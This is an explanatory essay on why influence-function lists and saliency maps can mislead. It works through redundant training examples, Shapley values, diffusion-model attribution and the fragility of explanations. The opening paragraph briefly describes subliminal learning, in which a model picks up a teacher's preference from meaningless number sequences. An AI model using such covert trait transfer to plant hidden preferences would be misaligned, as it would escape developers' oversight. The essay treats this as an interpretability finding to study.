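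Training examples can also cause a prediction without making sense to a reader. In research on what it calls subliminal learning, Anthropic describes a "student" model that came to prefer owls after training on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that liked owls. An accurate influence list for the student's answer "owl" would therefore consist of number sequences. A reader would learn nothing about owls from the list, although a developer would learn which file to remove.

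Defenders of influence lists can reply that "why" questions have more than one kind of answer. Someone who asks why a colleague has a Scottish accent usually wants to know where the colleague grew up, not how the tongue moves. This is a good defence of using the list to explain where a behaviour came from, but the list still doesn't explain how the model produced its answer.

Token-level explanations are incomplete in the same way. A map that highlights "not" doesn't show what the model did with the word. In the tests with planted shortcuts, highlighting found both words of an ordered pair but didn't show that their order mattered.

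### Two examples that each suffice

Influence scores estimate the effect of removing one training example while keeping all the others. If two identical examples are each enough to produce a prediction, a situation philosophers call overdetermination, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both score near zero.

A small linear model shows how badly this can distort a list. The model gives each word a weight and labels a review positive if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. Training minimises half the squared error against labels of +1 and −1, summed over the reviews, plus a penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$ on each weight $\theta$.

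In the training set, two identical positive reviews contain "gripping", one positive review contains "tender", and ten negative reviews contain "overlong". The model scores no other words in these reviews. A word that appears in $k$ reviews with the same label gets a weight of size $k/(k+0.1)$, so the weights are +0.952 for "gripping", +0.909 for "tender" and −0.990 for "overlong". A test review with all three words gets a total of 0.871, so the model labels it positive.

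The influence function estimates the effect of deleting one supporting review by dividing the review's misfit (1 minus the word's weight) by the curvature ($k + 0.1$). For a "gripping" review, the estimate is 0.048/2.1, or 0.023.

| Reviews removed | Estimated fall in the total | Fall after retraining | New total | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with "gripping" | 0.023 | 0.043 | +0.83 | Positive |
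| Both with "gripping" | 0.045 | 0.952 | −0.08 | Negative |
| The one with "tender" | 0.083 | 0.909 | −0.04 | Negative |

The two "gripping" reviews together determine the label, and their joint effect is slightly larger than the "tender" review's. Yet exact leave-one-out retraining makes the "tender" review look 21 times as important as either of them. Better approximations would not fix this, because the true effect of removing one copy is small.

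Published examples follow the same pattern. In a toy dataset in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), only the point without neighbours has a nonzero leave-one-out value. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes two copyright owners with nearly identical data, each of whom would appear to have contributed almost nothing.

Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish necessary training examples from sufficient ones. Most influence methods look for the most necessary examples, those whose removal would make the model worse even if all the others remained. Research on compressing datasets looks for a sufficient set, a small selection that can replace the full dataset. In the linear model, neither "gripping" review is necessary, but one is sufficient to give the word a weight of 0.909. A reader who sees neither on the list may wrongly conclude that such reviews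 had no effect.

Highlighting words has the same problem. Suppose a classifier's output is the number of negative words in a review, capped at 1, and the review contains "dull" and "tedious". Deleting either word leaves the output at 1, and the slope for each is zero, so gradient times input gives both a score of zero. Integrated gradients does better, giving each word a score of 0.5, because as both words are scaled up together from zero, the output rises to 1 by the halfway point and then stays there.

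Combinations of words are also easy to test directly. A ten-word review has 1,024 subsets of words, and running a classifier on all of them takes seconds, but testing every subset of ten training examples would take 1,024 training runs.

### Scoring groups instead

Scoring the two "gripping" reviews as a group with an influence function doesn't resolve the redundancy objection. The function adds their individual scores, which gives 0.045 instead of 0.952 and still ranks the pair below the "tender" review.

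Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derive the size of this error for identical copies. If $I$ is the summed estimate for $m$ copies and $h$ is the leverage of one copy, a Newton step gives

$$\text{effect of removing all } m \text{ copies} \approx \frac{I}{1 - mh}$$

In the linear model this is exact, because the loss is quadratic. Each "gripping" review has a leverage of 1/2.1, so the sum for the pair is too small by a factor of 21. The factor for the "tender" review is 11. The error is largest when few other examples remain from which the model could learn the same thing.

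Koh and colleagues found that such errors mostly did not spoil the ranking of groups in real data, though they had expected them to. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets. From each dataset they built 1,700 groups, which contained 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Many of the groups consisted of similar examples. The summed scores were often far smaller than the effects measured by retraining, but their Spearman correlation with those effects was between 0.89 and 0.99.

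Koh and colleagues also scored the MNLI training pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them. The number of pairs a worker contributed did not predict the worker's influence on test performance. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 pairs. When they removed all of those pairs and retrained the model, performance changed in the direction the scores had indicated. This is good evidence for scoring large, natural groups in simple models, but Koh and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to neural networks. Fine-tuned language models have far more parameters than training examples, so high leverage, and errors like those in the table, are more likely in these models.

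Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of examples in a group. If $u_i$ is the parameter shift for example $i$, $N$ the number of training examples and $H_f$ the curvature of the quantity to be explained, the correction to the summed score is

$$\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j} u_i^\top H_f\, u_j$$

A pair's term is positive when the two examples change that quantity in similar ways. Across six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, the corrected scores tracked the effects of removing groups much better than plain sums did. But the correction would not fix the estimate for the linear model. Its total is a linear function of the weights, so $H_f$ is zero and the estimate for the pair stays at 0.045. The error comes from the estimated parameter shifts, which Heo and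 colleagues do not correct.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handle redundancy differently. An example's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding it when training examples are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Whichever "gripping" review comes first adds 0.909 and the other adds 0.043, so each gets 0.476, and the two values add up to the pair's full effect. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) similarly proves that, in a model where any one member of a cluster is enough, every leave-one-out value is exactly zero, while the Shapley value divides the cluster's worth equally among its members.

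Equal division still produces a poor list. With ten copies of the "gripping" review, each would get 0.099 and rank far below the "tender" review, even though the ten together matter more. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects to equal division because someone who copies a dataset would receive half its value. That is a serious fault when the values determine payments. For an explanation, it is sensible to merge the copies into one entry and score it.

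Exact Shapley values require up to $2^n$ trained models for $n$ examples. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, a common sampling method needs on the order of $n^2$ training runs, or about 100 million for 10,000 examples. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) therefore divides the training data into a few subsets in advance and scores the subsets instead of individual examples. Ten subsets require at most 1,024 models.

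Someone then has to choose the subsets. Among 10,000 examples there are about 50 million possible pairs and about 3 × 10³³ possible groups of ten, so searching all of them is infeasible. Exact copies are easy to group, but grouping examples that taught the model the same thing requires guessing what it learned, which the explanation was supposed to reveal.

### Influence spread over a whole training set

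Redundancy may extend far beyond a pair of copies. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied this redundancy in image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. They asked how much each generated picture could change if the training data had lacked any single image, all images of any one person, or all works by any one artist.

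Retraining for every unit would have taken too long, so Dai and Gifford built generators from components trained on different selections of the data and averaged the components' outputs. To remove a unit, they dropped every component trained on it. They chose the selections so that the remaining components together still covered all the other data.

They built 24 of these generators, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. The largest change that removing any unit could cause was smaller for generators trained on more images. For one picture from a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest training image was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work from the training set left the picture largely unchanged. In a test with purely black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical no matter which unit was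 removed.

Two checks make the result more convincing. Dai and Gifford trained 1,280 ordinary models from scratch, leaving one image out of each, and found the same decline from training sets of 256 images to sets of 1,024. They also divided the data into 96 units at every size, so that each removal took away the same share, and the decline remained.

They suspect that the important features of the data are repeated throughout the training set, and expect the same to hold for other kinds of models. They did not test language models, but Grosse and colleagues' finding that most of the influence on a large model's answers came from very many passages fits this idea. There are exceptions, since image generators occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly.

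The study removed only one unit at a time, so it does not show that larger groups lack influence. But natural groups may be hard to define. In an interview for Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai discussed David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. A generator that had never seen the painting might still produce something like it from parodies and other echoes of it in the data. A group made up of Hockney's works would leave those out.

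The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that although leaving out one example among millions will rarely change a model much, one can still ask which examples had the largest effect on a particular prediction. But those examples may be unrepresentative. Suppose 100,000 ordinary passages each raise an answer's log-probability by one unit, and ten unusual ones raise it by three units each. A correct top-ten list would contain only the unusual passages, which account for 0.03% of the total increase. Printing that percentage beside the list would at least warn readers of this.

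Saliency maps of short texts avoid this problem because they score every word and the reader sees all the scores. A saliency map of a book-length prompt would have the same problem.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Han and colleagues call both influence functions and input-word highlighting faithful by construction. For influence functions, this is true only of the exact derivative, which no one computes for a large language model. Damping, random sampling, compressed gradients and omitted layers all change the result.

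In a deep network, an example's influence score is closer to the proximal Bregman response function than to the result of retraining without that example. Readers can therefore misinterpret even an accurate score, because most people would take a high one to mean that the model would have answered differently without the example.

A backward pass computes the slopes in a gradient-based saliency map exactly, so approximation is not an issue. Interpreting the slopes is still a problem, because they describe only the effects of tiny changes. For example, the slopes in the capped classifier above are correctly zero for the only two words that matter.

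Both kinds of explanation therefore need independent tests. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied the model randomisation test to saliency maps for images and found that some methods produced nearly the same map for a network with random parameters as for a trained one. Plain gradients passed, as influence scores did in Hanawa and colleagues' version of the test. Passing does not establish that a method is reliable, since gradient times input also depends on the model but missed most of the single words that Bastings and colleagues had planted.

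### Tiny changes to the input

If two inputs look the same and get the same prediction, one would expect similar explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on image classifiers for both kinds of explanation. They changed the pixels of test images imperceptibly and kept only changes that did not alter the predicted label.

The tests of saliency maps used 512 images from ImageNet. After random changes to the pixels, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disrupt the map had a larger effect, and in one photograph of a lorry they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients could also be manipulated, though less easily than the other methods.

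In one test of influence functions, researchers trained the last layer of a network on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers and explained its predictions for 200 others. They then altered each of those 200 pictures to lower the scores of its three most influential training images. On average, only two of the original top five stayed in the top five, and the old and new rankings were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the order almost reversed, and the training images that had counted most for the prediction now counted most against it. Random changes affected the rankings much less, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the old and new scores.

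Both kinds of explanation fail here because they start from a gradient at the test input, and in a deep network a small change to that input can sharply change the gradient's direction. For an influence function, the training gradients and the Hessian stay the same, but the test gradient multiplies all of them, so the influence scores can still change.

Ghorbani and colleagues partly defend the methods, arguing that a saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. By that argument the maps are faithful, but only in a neighbourhood so small that they are of little use to someone asking about the picture as a whole.

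It is uncertain how far this carries over to text, because even small changes to words, such as a typing error or a synonym, are visible to a reader, and because the influence scores came from a single layer. The check is still easy to copy. A researcher can replace a word in the test input with a synonym, confirm that the prediction is the same, and compare the two explanations.

### Access to weights and training data

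Outsiders cannot compute influence scores for most of the leading language models, because the companies that build them publish neither the parameters nor the training data. Many open models are released with their parameters but not their pretraining data. Models with published data, such as OLMo, are the exception.

This objection concerns who can use the explanation, not whether the list is one, but it does affect how far anyone should trust it. A company could publish influence lists for its own model, and its customers would have no way to recompute the scores or check whether the company had left out embarrassing sources. They couldn't test the lists by retraining the model either. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that training some of the most advanced models even once is too expensive for anyone outside industry.

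This objection applies less to token-level explanations. Gradient methods require the model's parameters, but an outsider can delete a word from a prompt, send it again and compare the answers. LIME works in the same way if the company returns probabilities, or if the outsider repeats each query often enough to estimate them.

A firm that fine-tunes an open model on its own data has the parameters and every fine-tuning example, so it can compute influence scores for that stage. The resulting list will always contain fine-tuning examples, even when the answer comes entirely from pretraining. The firm can check for this by asking the original model the same question. If the original model gives the same answer, the answer probably did not come from the firm's data.
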